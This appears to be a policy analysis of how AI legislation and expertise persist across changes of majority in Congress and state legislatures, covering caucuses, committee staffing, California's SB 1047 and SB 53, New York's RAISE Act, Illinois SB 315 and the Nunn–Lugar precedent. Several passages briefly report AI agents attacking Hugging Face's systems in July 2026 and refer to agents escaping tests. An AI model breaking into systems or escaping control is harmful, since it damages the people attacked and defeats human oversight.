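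The CREATE AI Act is better evidence. Eshoo and McCaul were partners on it in 2024, according to *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas at Full Committee Markup*, and Obernolte and Beyer took it over from Eshoo, so the bill went from one pair of caucus leaders to the next. But the caucus could not get it a hearing. In Nextgov's *House AI Task Force member optimistic Congress will move on group's recs* (2025), Beyer said members had reintroduced all the earlier bills and no committee had taken any of them up.

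The caucus's leaders also passed on contacts. McNerney and Gonzalez organised forums on AI education with SeedAI, a nonprofit that later endorsed the reintroduced CREATE AI Act.

Some of the most durable partnerships did not depend on a caucus. *Young Introduces Bill to Promote and Understand the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Sen. Todd Young, 2017) announced a bill from Young, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey, with Delaney and Olson as partners in the House. Delaney and Olson have since left the House, but Cantwell and Young were still introducing AI bills together in February 2026. Senators' six-year terms probably explain much of the difference.

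On its web page, the Senate AI Caucus counts 15 bills that have become law since 2019. A caucus cannot pass legislation, so these are its members' successes. The caucus has no staff, so the page gets little upkeep. Its list of 17 members still includes Mike Braun and Mitt Romney, who left the Senate in January 2025, alongside Jon Husted, who arrived that month.

### Networks for aides

Members' aides do the caucuses' work, so they may share as much knowledge through informal contacts with each other as through the caucuses. The Foundation for American Innovation runs the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship, which trains groups of mid-career staff from Congress and the administration, according to Transformer. The foundation also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which offers more senior people dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Stanford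 University's institute for human-centred AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

Unlike a committee's files, the contacts an aide makes through these networks can move with the aide to a new job. A Republican aide who left Congress for the administration in 2025 could still call former classmates on a committee. A conservative fellowship may help most with the shortage of technical talent on the right, but it can do little to introduce the two parties' aides to each other. Aides who learn about AI by visiting AI companies will learn much of it from people with a stake in how AI is regulated.

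Representative Obernolte invites colleagues from both parties to dinner at his Capitol Hill home every month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Obernolte* (2026). He copied the idea from dinners he attended as a state legislator in California.

### What a new majority changes

When a chamber changes hands, the parties redivide committee chairmanships, budgets and staff. A caucus survives the change easily because it has no comparable posts or resources for the new majority to claim.

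The new majority chairs every committee and gets more seats on each. Its chairs decide which bills get hearings and votes, and can usually subpoena documents and witnesses. The old chair normally becomes the ranking member, who leads the minority on the committee and can question witnesses and offer amendments but cannot set the agenda.

The parties also divide the staff money again. In the 1990s most Senate committees gave the majority two-thirds of their funds, according to the Congressional Research Service. In 2005 Senate leaders guaranteed the minority at least 40% of the salary money left after paying clerks and administrators who serve both parties. They divided office space to match, according to a U.S. Senate report from that Congress. In the House, the minority expects at least a third of a committee's staff and funds.

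Those ratios allow a rough estimate of how many staff must leave when party control changes. Suppose a Senate committee can afford 50 party staff at similar salaries, 30 for the majority and 20 for the minority. The old majority must cut ten people, a third of its staff, and the new majority can hire ten. On a House committee with 60 party staff divided 40 to 20, the old majority must cut half its staff and the new majority can double its own.

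After a party wins control, up to half its committee staff may be new in the months when it has the most influence. Aides who stayed through the years in the minority are valuable then because they know the old bills and can train the newcomers.

The parties set these shares by agreement, which can take time. After the 2002 election left the Senate divided 51 to 48 with one independent, Democrats argued for staff in proportion to their seats, and the dispute lasted until 15 January 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Committee Funding for the House and Senate, 108th Congress*.

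A committee's official records belong to the chamber and go to the National Archives. The public generally has to wait 20 years to see Senate records and 30 years to see House records, but a committee can borrow back its own. Members own their personal office papers and may give them to a university or throw them away. Aides' private notes on a negotiation are the most useful papers for the next attempt at a bill, but neither party has much reason to leave them for the other.

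### January 2025

Republicans took the Senate in January 2025 and kept the House. The chairs of the main committees that handle AI changed in both chambers.

| Committee | Work on AI | Chair in 2024 | Chair from January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate Commerce | Standards, testing and research | Maria Cantwell (D) | Ted Cruz (R) |
| Senate Homeland Security | Federal agencies' use and purchase of AI | Gary Peters (D) | Rand Paul (R) |
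| Senate Judiciary | Copyright, liability and crime | Dick Durbin (D) | Chuck Grassley (R) |
| House Science | Research and standards | Frank Lucas (R) | Brian Babin (R) |
| House Energy and Commerce | Consumer protection and commercial AI | Cathy McMorris Rodgers (R) | Brett Guthrie (R) |

The House committee chairs changed even though Republicans kept their majority. Lucas reached House Republicans' limit on how long a member can lead a committee, and McMorris Rodgers retired. The new chairs could at least inherit the previous Republican chairs' staff and files, although a chair may bring in different people.

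The Senate took about eight weeks to settle its new committee arrangements. It approved the minority's committee seats on 7 January, the Commerce Committee submitted its budget on 19 February, and the Senate agreed to committee funding on 27 February, according to LegiList's *Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation*. The previous funding was due to run out a day later. Until the Senate agreed to the new funding, aides to the old majority could not be sure how many of them would keep their jobs.

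After the 2024 election put Cantwell's party in the minority, she still had the text of her AI standards bill and a Republican partner in Young, but she could no longer put the bill on the committee's agenda. The sponsors did not reintroduce it for more than a year.

House Democrats had the same difficulty in 2026. Their committee leaders asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours, according to the National Law Review. The Democrats knew what to ask for, but the companies could refuse because the minority cannot issue subpoenas.

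### The election of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. By 25 November they had at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). Three races were undecided, one in Minnesota and two in Louisiana that were headed for December runoffs. In the Senate, Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats.

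Even with these large majorities, Democrats could not pass an AI law alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to vote in favor. President Trump has opposed binding rules on AI safety, and overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and, unless Democrats win some of the open races, 31 Republican House members.

A veto override is possible if the AI provisions are part of a larger bill. Three of the four sets of laws that the Senate AI Caucus lists as its early achievements were in the defence bill for 2021. Trump vetoed that bill for reasons unrelated to AI, and both chambers overrode him.

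The new Congress will also have many inexperienced offices. In *A Political Shakeup* (2026), the law firm Akin expected more than 95 new House members, over a fifth of the chamber, and 17 to 19 new senators. Six of the new House members have served before. The others will start without files, and most of their predecessors' aides will have had to find other jobs.

### Who will be back

Most of the senators behind the main AI bills will return. Cantwell, Young and Heinrich were not up for election, and neither were Cruz and Josh Hawley, who opened the Senate investigation of OpenAI. Rounds, John Hickenlooper and Cory Booker were up for election, and their parties kept all three seats. Marsha Blackburn, the other sponsor of Cantwell's bill, is a less certain partner because she entered the race for governor of Tennessee.

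Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee again. She has called for enforceable federal standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. The reporting requirement would be a much stronger version of the incident-tracking provision dropped from her bill in 2024.

On the other two Senate committees in the table, Democrats win back the chairs, but Peters and Durbin, who last held them, are both retiring. Peters was the Homeland Security Committee's senior Democrat for years, and he and Markey asked for GAO's assessment of generative AI. The committee's Democratic aides may stay on, but a new chair will choose the priorities.

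The Senate AI Caucus is losing more Republicans than Democrats. Of the five Republicans on its list who served in the 119th Congress, only Rounds and Young remain. Cynthia Lummis and Joni Ernst are retiring, and Husted lost to Sherrod Brown (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The caucus has relied on support from both parties, so it will need to recruit Republicans just as its Democrats gain control.

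In the House, Babin and Guthrie lose their chairs regardless of who holds their seats. Virginia Foxx, who chaired the committee that sets the terms of floor debate, lost her seat by 330 votes after a recount, according to CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992*. Jan Schakowsky, the senior Democrat on the consumer protection subcommittee, is retiring. Zoe Lofgren was the senior Democrat on the Science Committee and would normally be first in line to chair it, though House Democrats vote on their chairs.

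The founding membership of the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus is the best sign of which House members intend to continue. George Whitesides, Nathaniel Moran and Beyer launched the caucus on 19 November and describe it as the first to focus on AI safety. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) lists 26 founding members besides the three co-chairs. They include Obernolte and Matsui, who lead the older caucus with Beyer. They also include four of the FRONTIER Act's six sponsors (all except Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin) and both sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act. April McClain Delaney, whose husband founded the older caucus and previously held her seat, is also on the list. Members who had just lost or retired would have had little reason to join, but the list does not prove that everyone on it will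 return.

The new caucus plans to gather developers, experts and officials to brief members and aides whenever a serious AI incident occurs. It also promises to connect offices with outside experts, which would help a new aide learn the subject quickly if somebody in the three co-chairs' offices has time to organise it. The caucus launched with less than seven weeks of the 119th Congress left, so it will have to register again almost at once.

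### How AI becomes a party issue

Knowledge is much more likely to survive a change of majority if both parties want to use it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026), studied how cooperation on AI began in the states and why it may not last. In December 2021 they sent a survey to 7,355 state legislators. Only 129 offices (about 2%) replied, though they came from 44 states. The researchers also followed the hearings and votes behind AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado.

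In the survey, 65% of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no clear difference between the parties. But the parties disagreed about how to do it, and 67% of Democrats favored formal regulation compared with 38% of Republicans. Support for increasing government's capacity and expertise in AI was also about 31 percentage points lower among Republicans. If members of Congress feel the same way, paying for permanent experts could become a partisan dispute.

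The sample had about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so even if it were random, these percentages could easily be off by 10 to 14 points for each party. People who answer a survey about AI are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and nobody in California or Texas took part.

In one case study, Idaho legislators considered a 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial. A trade group for bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, had helped to draft it. Greg Chaney, the bill's Republican sponsor, first wanted to require proof that the tools were free of bias, but other members disputed that there was a bias problem. He dropped that requirement and kept one that the public be able to inspect the tools. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

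In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law that made employers tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews. Two years later, some Republicans voted against requiring certain employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity. Colorado's 2021 law on discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote, with insurers on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.

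Jacobson and colleagues conclude that the parties cooperate on AI more easily while it looks like a new problem, and start to divide when a bill ties it to something they already contest, such as racial discrimination or the size of government. A skilled sponsor can choose which existing debate to attach a bill to, a tactic the researchers call "subsystem shopping". In Colorado in 2022, sponsors covered both schools and police in one facial recognition bill, and some Republicans who had opposed the earlier insurance law supported the bill.

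Colorado therefore became less divided between 2021 and 2022, which does not fit a steady decline in cooperation. The survey and cases also predate ChatGPT. For later years, the researchers rely on other people's polling and on events such as Vance's speech in Paris. They examined only bills that became law, so they could not see whether party conflict stopped other bills. Their evidence that AI is already a party issue is less convincing than their explanation of how it becomes one.

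### The cross-party bills of 2026

The 2026 bills on dangerous AI fit that explanation fairly well. Neither party had an established position on AI agents that escape from a test, and the sponsors of the June draft left out discrimination, which would have reopened an old argument. The Kill Switch Act fits less well, because its shutdown orders are the kind of formal regulation that most Republicans in the survey disliked. Moran, a Republican, still sponsored it, which suggests that the type of problem mattered more than the type of rule, at least to him.

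But few members are involved. In MeriTalk's *Beyer Says Lawmakers Are Behind on AI Policy, Calls for Bipartisan Action*, from March 2026, Beyer guessed that about 25 House members were following AI policy seriously. In September he and nine colleagues, three of them Republicans, asked House leaders to take up AI safeguards, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*. That week, Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Speaker Mike Johnson cancelled a day of votes to start the election recess early.

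Six of the ten signatories were also in the new caucus in November. Eight of the caucus's 29 members are Republicans, including Moran. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the Republican share notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. The share is notable, but the eight would supply only about a quarter of the Republican votes needed to override a veto, even if every Democrat voted with them.

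The change of majority may also upset the compromise behind the FRONTIER Act, which combines federal duties for developers with limits on state rules. The National Law Review predicts that Congress will be far less likely to override state laws, because Democrats mostly want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. Akin thinks some Democrats might still accept limits on the states if the federal protections were strong enough.

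Lori Trahan, Obernolte's Democratic partner, has since released a separate draft that would let people sue developers for certain harms caused by AI and would not override state law. In January her party will control the committee that handles the FRONTIER Act. She and Obernolte could reintroduce the act unchanged on the first day, but she will have less reason to accept the limits on states that he asked for in 2026.

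## State frontier AI laws: individual sponsors and the organizations behind them

By November 2026, three states had enacted frontier AI laws but Congress had not. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, five days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. All three became law between the two peaks of attention to AI risk. California's earlier and much stricter bill, SB 1047, was written during the first peak and vetoed. The states therefore made most of their progress when Kingdon's theory predicts little, so somebody had to keep the work going between the peaks.

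### SB 1047: a senator and three sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, was known mainly for housing bills. He became interested in AI risk at "A.I. salons", where researchers, founders and activists argued about the technology, according to a New York Times report. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blogger's account based partly on anonymous supporters of SB 1047, Wiener's AI bill, quotes the report. Wiener published a detailed outline in September 2023 to gather comments and introduced the bill the following February, as he recalled in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (2024).

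In California, an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, and it usually helps develop the text and campaigns for the bill's passage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) lists three co-sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying arm of a research nonprofit; Encode Justice (now Encode), a youth group founded by teenagers; and Economic Security California Action, a progressive nonprofit that contributed the idea of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

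How much of the text these groups wrote is disputed. Dean Ball, a critic of the bill, claims in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that the Center for AI Safety drafted it "in all but name", but he gives no draft or email as proof. Astral Codex Ten credits the sponsors with many of the specifics, but its claim that the Center supplied the technical expertise is only a guess. Neither account credits Wiener's own aides, who must have done a good deal of the work on a bill that went through months of amendments.

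Ball also quotes Nathan Calvin, the Center's senior policy counsel, as saying that the Center set up the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. Wiener thus helped prompt the creation of the organisation that later supported him.

The April 2024 version would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Before training one, a developer would have had to rule out dangerous capabilities or adopt safeguards, including a way to shut the model down completely. Developers would have sent safety certificates to a new state office, and fines could have reached 10% of the model's development cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

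OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it and Anthropic came to favour it after it was amended. It passed the Assembly by 49 votes to 15 and the Senate by 29 to 9. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

### What Wiener changed after the veto

Newsom vetoed the bill mainly because it covered only the largest models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and because it did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then appointed an expert working group to provide that analysis, which reported in June 2025.

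Astral Codex Ten thought the first reason was insincere, because almost nobody wanted strict rules for small models. Newsom's signing of Wiener's next bill supports that view, because that bill was even narrower. It kept the same computing threshold and reserved its heaviest duties for the largest companies.

Supporters of SB 1047 disagreed with Ball about what to do after the veto. Ball suggested splitting the bill into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protection and transparency, and predicted that honest work on any one of them would produce something sensible. Astral Codex Ten replied that Wiener had already weakened the bill, that the big companies had ignored his concessions, and that Ball should show that at least one opponent would accept a weaker version. Ball's prediction was more accurate. SB 53 consists mostly of the transparency and whistleblower pieces, and within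 two years OpenAI was testifying in favour of a similar bill in Illinois.

SB 53 began in 2025 as a smaller bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. In July Wiener added safety rules that drew on the working group's report, as Encode AI (2025) announced. The Senate's 37–0 vote came before this expansion, so it shows little about support for the safety rules.

Two staff analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection show how much the bill changed that summer. The July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), describes committee amendments that would have required annual independent audits from 2030, when there might be enough qualified auditors. The second shows that the audit requirement was gone by September. Wiener had also accepted a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and developers could now keep their risk assessments of internally used models out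 of public view.

| | SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | SB 53, California (2025) | SB 315, Illinois (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Prevent unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm | Publish and follow a risk plan | Publish and follow a risk plan |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required | Not among the main duties |
| Who receives reports | A new state body | The existing emergency services office | The existing emergency agency and the attorney general |
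| Independent audits | Required | Planned from 2030, then dropped | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum fine | 10% of development cost, then 30% (April 2024 version) | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The earlier text of SB 53 made a loss of control reportable if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property". A late change limited this to death and injury. That change became important in July 2026, because the earlier wording would have been much more likely to cover the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's whistleblower protections also shrank, which several early supporters regretted, according to San Francisco Public Press.

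Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) called the signing the end of a "multi-year campaign". That group and Encode had sponsored both bills, but for SB 53 a newer nonprofit, the Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety Action Fund as a sponsor. Some of the Action Fund's experience stayed with the campaign because Calvin had moved to Encode.

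Wiener announced a campaign for Congress in October 2025, so California faced losing the author of its law within weeks of the signing.

### The RAISE Act and the campaign against Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, was the lead sponsor of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. He has a graduate degree in computer science and once worked at the data company Palantir, so he could judge technical objections without relying on an outside group.

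Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025. New York then brought it into line with SB 53, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Wiener's compromise was useful to other states because a governor and at least one major developer had already accepted it, but it also limited what New York could gain from Bores's own bill. MultiState lists mandatory audits among the provisions New York dropped, although WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) says the state required a single audit when a developer first became large enough to be covered.

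Bores was by then running for Congress in New York's 12th district in Manhattan, where Representative Jerry Nadler was retiring. Leading the Future, a political committee funded by the venture capital firm a16z, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others, began opposing him in November 2025. Bores is the only candidate it has opposed, and it spent more than $8 million against him, according to Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. It apparently aimed to warn other politicians, much as the cryptocurrency industry had done in 2024 by spending more than $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown.

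Committees that favour AI safety rules spent more than twice as much on Bores's side.

| Group | Position | Spending |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Against Bores | More than $8 million |
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, indirectly funded by Anthropic | For Bores | More than $13 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the cryptocurrency executive Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| DREAM NYC, backed by AI workers and people linked to effective altruism | For Bores | $2.5 million |

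Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, another assembly member, by about 39% to 35%. The result is hard to read as a verdict on AI regulation, because Lasher had endorsements from Nadler and Hochul and at least $10 million in support from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, more than Leading the Future spent. Bores also gained ground during the campaign. His chance of winning on the prediction market Kalshi was 10% when Leading the Future joined the race and 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought Bores national coverage and most of the money spent to help him. In his victory speech, Lasher distanced himself from both sets of AI donors.

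The race still shows how expensive it can be to become the public face of an AI law. A legislator in a less wealthy district, without Anthropic's money in support, might reasonably decide to work on something else. Bores said on election night that he would continue "the work we started here", according to Our Town Downtown's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I is “the Fight of Our Time”*. His Assembly term ends with 2026, so he will probably have to do it from outside the legislature.

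### Illinois passes what California dropped

The Illinois law also had an unsuccessful predecessor. In 2025 Representative Daniel Didech, a Democrat, sponsored HB 3506, which would have required AI developers to publish and follow safety protocols. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 3506* (2025), the bill went back that April to the House Rules Committee, where bills often stay. In 2026 Didech became the House sponsor of SB 315.

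The Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, also a Democrat, had a separate AI safety bill in committee, but she put the new text into SB 315, which was already on the Senate floor. SB 315 had started in January 2025 as an amendment to a predatory lending law, and the first floor amendment replaced its entire text (Digital Policy Alert, *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026). Edly-Allen announced the AI version on 13 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52 to 5 about a week later, and the House passed it unanimously before the end of the month.

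Illinois could move that quickly because it took most of its definitions and thresholds from California and New York, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as a common template. The bargaining was mainly over what to add. Schweikert's *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (2026) lists the state's emergency management agency, the Secure AI Project, Anthropic and Senate Republicans as the sources of the amendments.

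The main addition was a yearly independent audit, the requirement Wiener had given up. The Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained that the first version would let his next-door neighbour act as an auditor, so the sponsors defined who was eligible. A coalition of small AI companies objected that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework. TechNet, an industry association, said private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards.

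The sponsors kept the audits but delayed most of the law until 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026). That is two years earlier than the date in the clause that California dropped. Advocates won on audits in Illinois eight months after losing on them in California, and the same nonprofit was involved in both states.

Scott Wisor, the Secure AI Project's policy director, told Capitol News Illinois that the audits have a large gap. They test only compliance, so a company with a poor plan can pass. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced later that month, addresses this for the largest developers.

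OpenAI had fought SB 1047, but in April 2026 its representative told an Illinois Senate committee that California, New York and Illinois could together set a national direction. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315. Safety groups therefore can't take all the credit for the Illinois law, because the largest developers also wanted more states to adopt a framework they already had to follow.

### Legislators compared with organisations

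Legislators can do things that nonprofits can't, such as turn a lending bill into an AI bill and pass it in two weeks. They also have credibility with colleagues, who know that a sponsor must defend the bill to voters. Wiener and Bores both accepted personal sacrifices, which probably made their warnings about AI more believable but also made them targets. An industry that wants to discourage AI laws gains more from defeating one well-known sponsor than from attacking a nonprofit that few voters have heard of.

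Organisations can pay people to work on one subject for years and in several states at once. A state senator's few aides deal with everything from housing to wildfires, whereas Wisor can apply lessons from a defeat in one state capital to the next. But organisations are not always a lasting presence. The Action Fund sponsored one major California bill and was absent from the next. Many also depend on a few donors. Ball reports that the Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which leaves it open to the same criticism as the Horizon fellowship.

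The setbacks so far are a small but useful test.

| Setback | What the legislator did | What organisations did | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto of SB 1047, September 2024 | Wiener returned with SB 53 | Two of three sponsors stayed; the Secure AI Project joined | The computing threshold, CalCompute and whistleblower protection |
| HB 3506 stalls in Illinois, April 2025 | Didech returned as House sponsor of SB 315 | The Secure AI Project helped shape SB 315 | The duty to publish and follow a safety plan |
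| Audits dropped from SB 53, September 2025 | Wiener accepted the cut | The Secure AI Project worked on a bill with audits in Illinois | Audits, in another state |
| Bores loses his primary, June 2026 | Bores promised to continue | Groups had already helped pass the Illinois bill | The RAISE Act |

Within a state, the legislator seems to have mattered more than the organisations. The same person returned after both failed bills, and California's second attempt would have been much harder without a senator who knew why the first had failed. Newsom's working group also gave Wiener a reason to try again that no advocacy group could have given him. The organisations and the published text carried the proposals from state to state, since neither Wiener nor Bores had a vote in Illinois.

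In each state the sponsor was still in the legislature when the law passed, so there is not yet an example of the hardest case, in which an organisation revives a bill after its sponsor has left. New York may provide one if the legislature tries to strengthen the RAISE Act without Bores. I expect the groups would find another sponsor there fairly easily, because amending an existing law takes less courage than proposing the first one.

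### What gets a legislator's attention

Advocates who lose a sponsor must interest a new one, often by emailing a busy office. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff tested ways to do this in a field experiment published in 2023. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed policy material to more than 7,000 state legislators, randomly varying whether an office received a story about AI, expert information about it, or a plainer message.

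They measured engagement by whether people clicked links in the email and whether they signed up for a webinar. Stories and expert information raised engagement by about the same amount compared with the plainer message. That is surprising for such a technical subject, and it suggests that an organisation needs both people who can tell a story and people who understand the models.

Random assignment makes this experiment better evidence of cause and effect than anything in the histories of the state bills. But it measured clicks, which take a second and may come from an aide or an intern. It can show how to start a conversation with an office, but not how to keep a sponsor through a veto or an $8 million advertising campaign.

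### Which ideas lasted in federal policy

Officials can take an interest in an idea for years without making it a rule. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) examined 63 federal AI strategy documents from 2016 to 2020 and recorded the problems, events and solutions in them. Schiff wanted to know whether federal policy still followed the traditional approach to technology, which emphasises growth, competition with other countries and expert advice, or had moved towards social goals and public participation.

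Ethics appeared often in general statements of purpose, perhaps more than for any earlier technology. It appeared much less in the specific proposals, most of which called for research funding, a larger technical workforce, better access to data and responses to military risks. Privacy, transparency and trust carried over into the proposals more than fairness, inequality and human rights did, though officials often justified even the first three as ways to get more people to use AI. Many documents called for public participation, but most of the concrete recommendations named experts from industry or government.

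Schiff suggests that the surviving ideas had a plausible technical fix and did not challenge the aim of promoting innovation. He presents this explanation as preliminary, and documents alone cannot show who argued for what. Still, it fits the state bills fairly well. In California, transparency survived every round of bargaining, but the duty to prevent unreasonable risk was lost with the veto. An organisation that keeps promoting an idea may also have to find a version of it that companies will accept.

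### Did safety advocates act too early?

Two months after the veto of SB 1047, Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that safety advocates had misused the policy window that opened with ChatGPT. He wrote that they had tried to regulate systems that did not yet exist, such as models that could help with large cyberattacks or escape their users' control.

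He thought this had three drawbacks. Advocates had to describe frightening scenarios to justify strict rules, and they lost credibility when evidence suggested that some dangers, such as AI-assisted pathogen design, were less immediate than policymakers had come to believe. The rules would burden companies at once but bring the public no benefit for years. And during a fight over a bill like SB 1047, opponents would get to know each other and could organise faster the next time.

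Leicht would have put the effort into institutions such as the AI safety institutes in the US and Britain. They had gained expertise with little opposition, and governments would listen to them when the risks became more concrete. He admitted that his argument is weaker if AI capabilities jump suddenly, because there may be no smaller disaster to act on first.

The state laws are good evidence against his warning about the opposition. Opponents knew each other by 2025 and weakened SB 53, but they could not stop it. By 2026 OpenAI, one of the strongest opponents, had changed sides. SB 1047 also helped produce its successor, because Newsom's veto of it led him to appoint the working group. Without that fight, California might have had neither the group's report nor a senator committed to using it.

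Leicht's doubts about ambitious regulation have held up better. He questioned whether early advocacy had made a comprehensive safety law by 2028 any more likely, and none of the three state laws is comprehensive. They mostly require companies to publish plans and follow them. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that such modest standards could lead to stronger rules or become "locked in as the long-term norm".

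The complaint that SB 1047 addressed capabilities that did not exist has held up poorly. By May 2026, Wisor could tell Illinois senators that three leading companies had reported that their own models might meaningfully help someone build a biological weapon. In July, AI agents broke into a real company's systems. SB 1047 was about two years early, but California took longer than that to get from Wiener's outline of September 2023 to a law in force in January 2026, so an advocate who had waited for proof would have started far too late.

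Institutions also proved less secure than Leicht hoped, though he did warn that the American institute was vulnerable. The Trump administration later renamed it. Lasting institutions were not entirely neglected, since senators had tried to establish the institute in law with the Future of AI Innovation Act in 2024.

Rules and institutions also overlap, because the state laws give permanent agencies new work. From January 2027, California's emergency services office must report every year on the safety incidents it has reviewed, and the Department of Technology must advise on whether the law's definitions need updating. Some state employees will therefore have to keep up with frontier AI, even in years when no senator asks about it.

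## Arms control and climate: what long-serving staff carried through quiet years

AI law is too new to show what an aide can sustain over ten or twenty years, but nuclear arms control and climate policy are old enough, and participants in both have written down who did what.

The best-known arms control case is the Nunn–Lugar programme, under which the United States paid to guard and dismantle the weapons of the former Soviet Union. Its sponsors were Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat who chaired the Armed Services Committee, and Senator Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican who was a senior member of the Foreign Relations Committee. The Senate passed their proposal in November 1991, 12 days after a similar one collapsed.

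### Two attempts in one month

In August 1991, Soviet hardliners briefly held President Mikhail Gorbachev captive in a failed coup. Senator Sam Nunn visited him in Moscow soon afterwards. On Russia Matters, a Harvard website, Nunn recalls asking Gorbachev whether he had kept full control of the nuclear arsenal while captive. Gorbachev did not answer, and Nunn worked on a proposal with his staff on the plane home.

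Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, had meanwhile proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid. During negotiations on the annual defence bill, he and Nunn combined their ideas into one package that would fund humanitarian aid, housing for Soviet officers and the dismantling of warheads. The White House gave them little support, many members saw the package as foreign aid, and the two chairmen withdrew it on 13 November. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013) collects the main histories and memoirs of the episode.

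Six days later, David Hamburg, president of the Carnegie Corporation, a foundation, brought three researchers to meet Nunn and Lugar. One of them, Ashton Carter of Harvard, presented *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, a new study of how control over the warheads could fail if the country broke up. Carter and three Senate aides, Robert Bell, Richard Combs and Ken Myers, stayed behind to draft a bill. Carter repeated his briefing to 16 senators over breakfast on 21 November. The Senate passed the proposal 86 to 8 on 25 November, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December.

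The second version had a Republican sponsor and was easier to defend. The senators asked for $500 million to secure and destroy weapons, separate from $200 million in humanitarian aid, and presented the weapons money as spending on American security. The Department of War's *Carter* gives the final sum as $400 million. The proposal passed as an amendment to H.R. 3807, a bill to implement a treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

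In their memoir, Carter and William Perry, another of the researchers, instead put the vote on 28 November and the amendment in the annual defence bill. The earlier date, from a National Defense University study, is almost certainly right, because 28 November 1991 was Thanksgiving. The error is minor, but much of what historians know about the drafting comes from the same memoir.

### What the aides already knew

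Bell spent six years at the Congressional Research Service before joining the Senate's committee staff in 1981, according to the Wilson Center's *Robert G. Bell*. He worked for Charles Percy, a Republican, for four years and then for Nunn. By the time Carter gave his briefing, Bell had worked for Congress for about 16 years.

The senators had also studied the subject together as founding members of the Arms Control Observer Group, formed in 1985 to send senators to watch negotiations with the Soviet Union. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Evolution of the Senate Arms Control Observer Group* describes regular closed briefings for members and aides, some of whom could read classified papers.

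Carter's study therefore gave the aides evidence and detail on a problem they already understood. According to Carter and Perry, Bell, Combs and Myers were already working on a similar scheme when they met Carter. A former member of the Harvard project's staff thought that without its findings Congress might not have had "the content with which to fill its legislative response". Soskis thinks Nunn could perhaps have passed something similar without the study, but not as quickly. His report is on the website of Open Philanthropy, which has an interest in examples of successful philanthropy, but he acknowledges what he could not establish, including how much of the study went into the bill.

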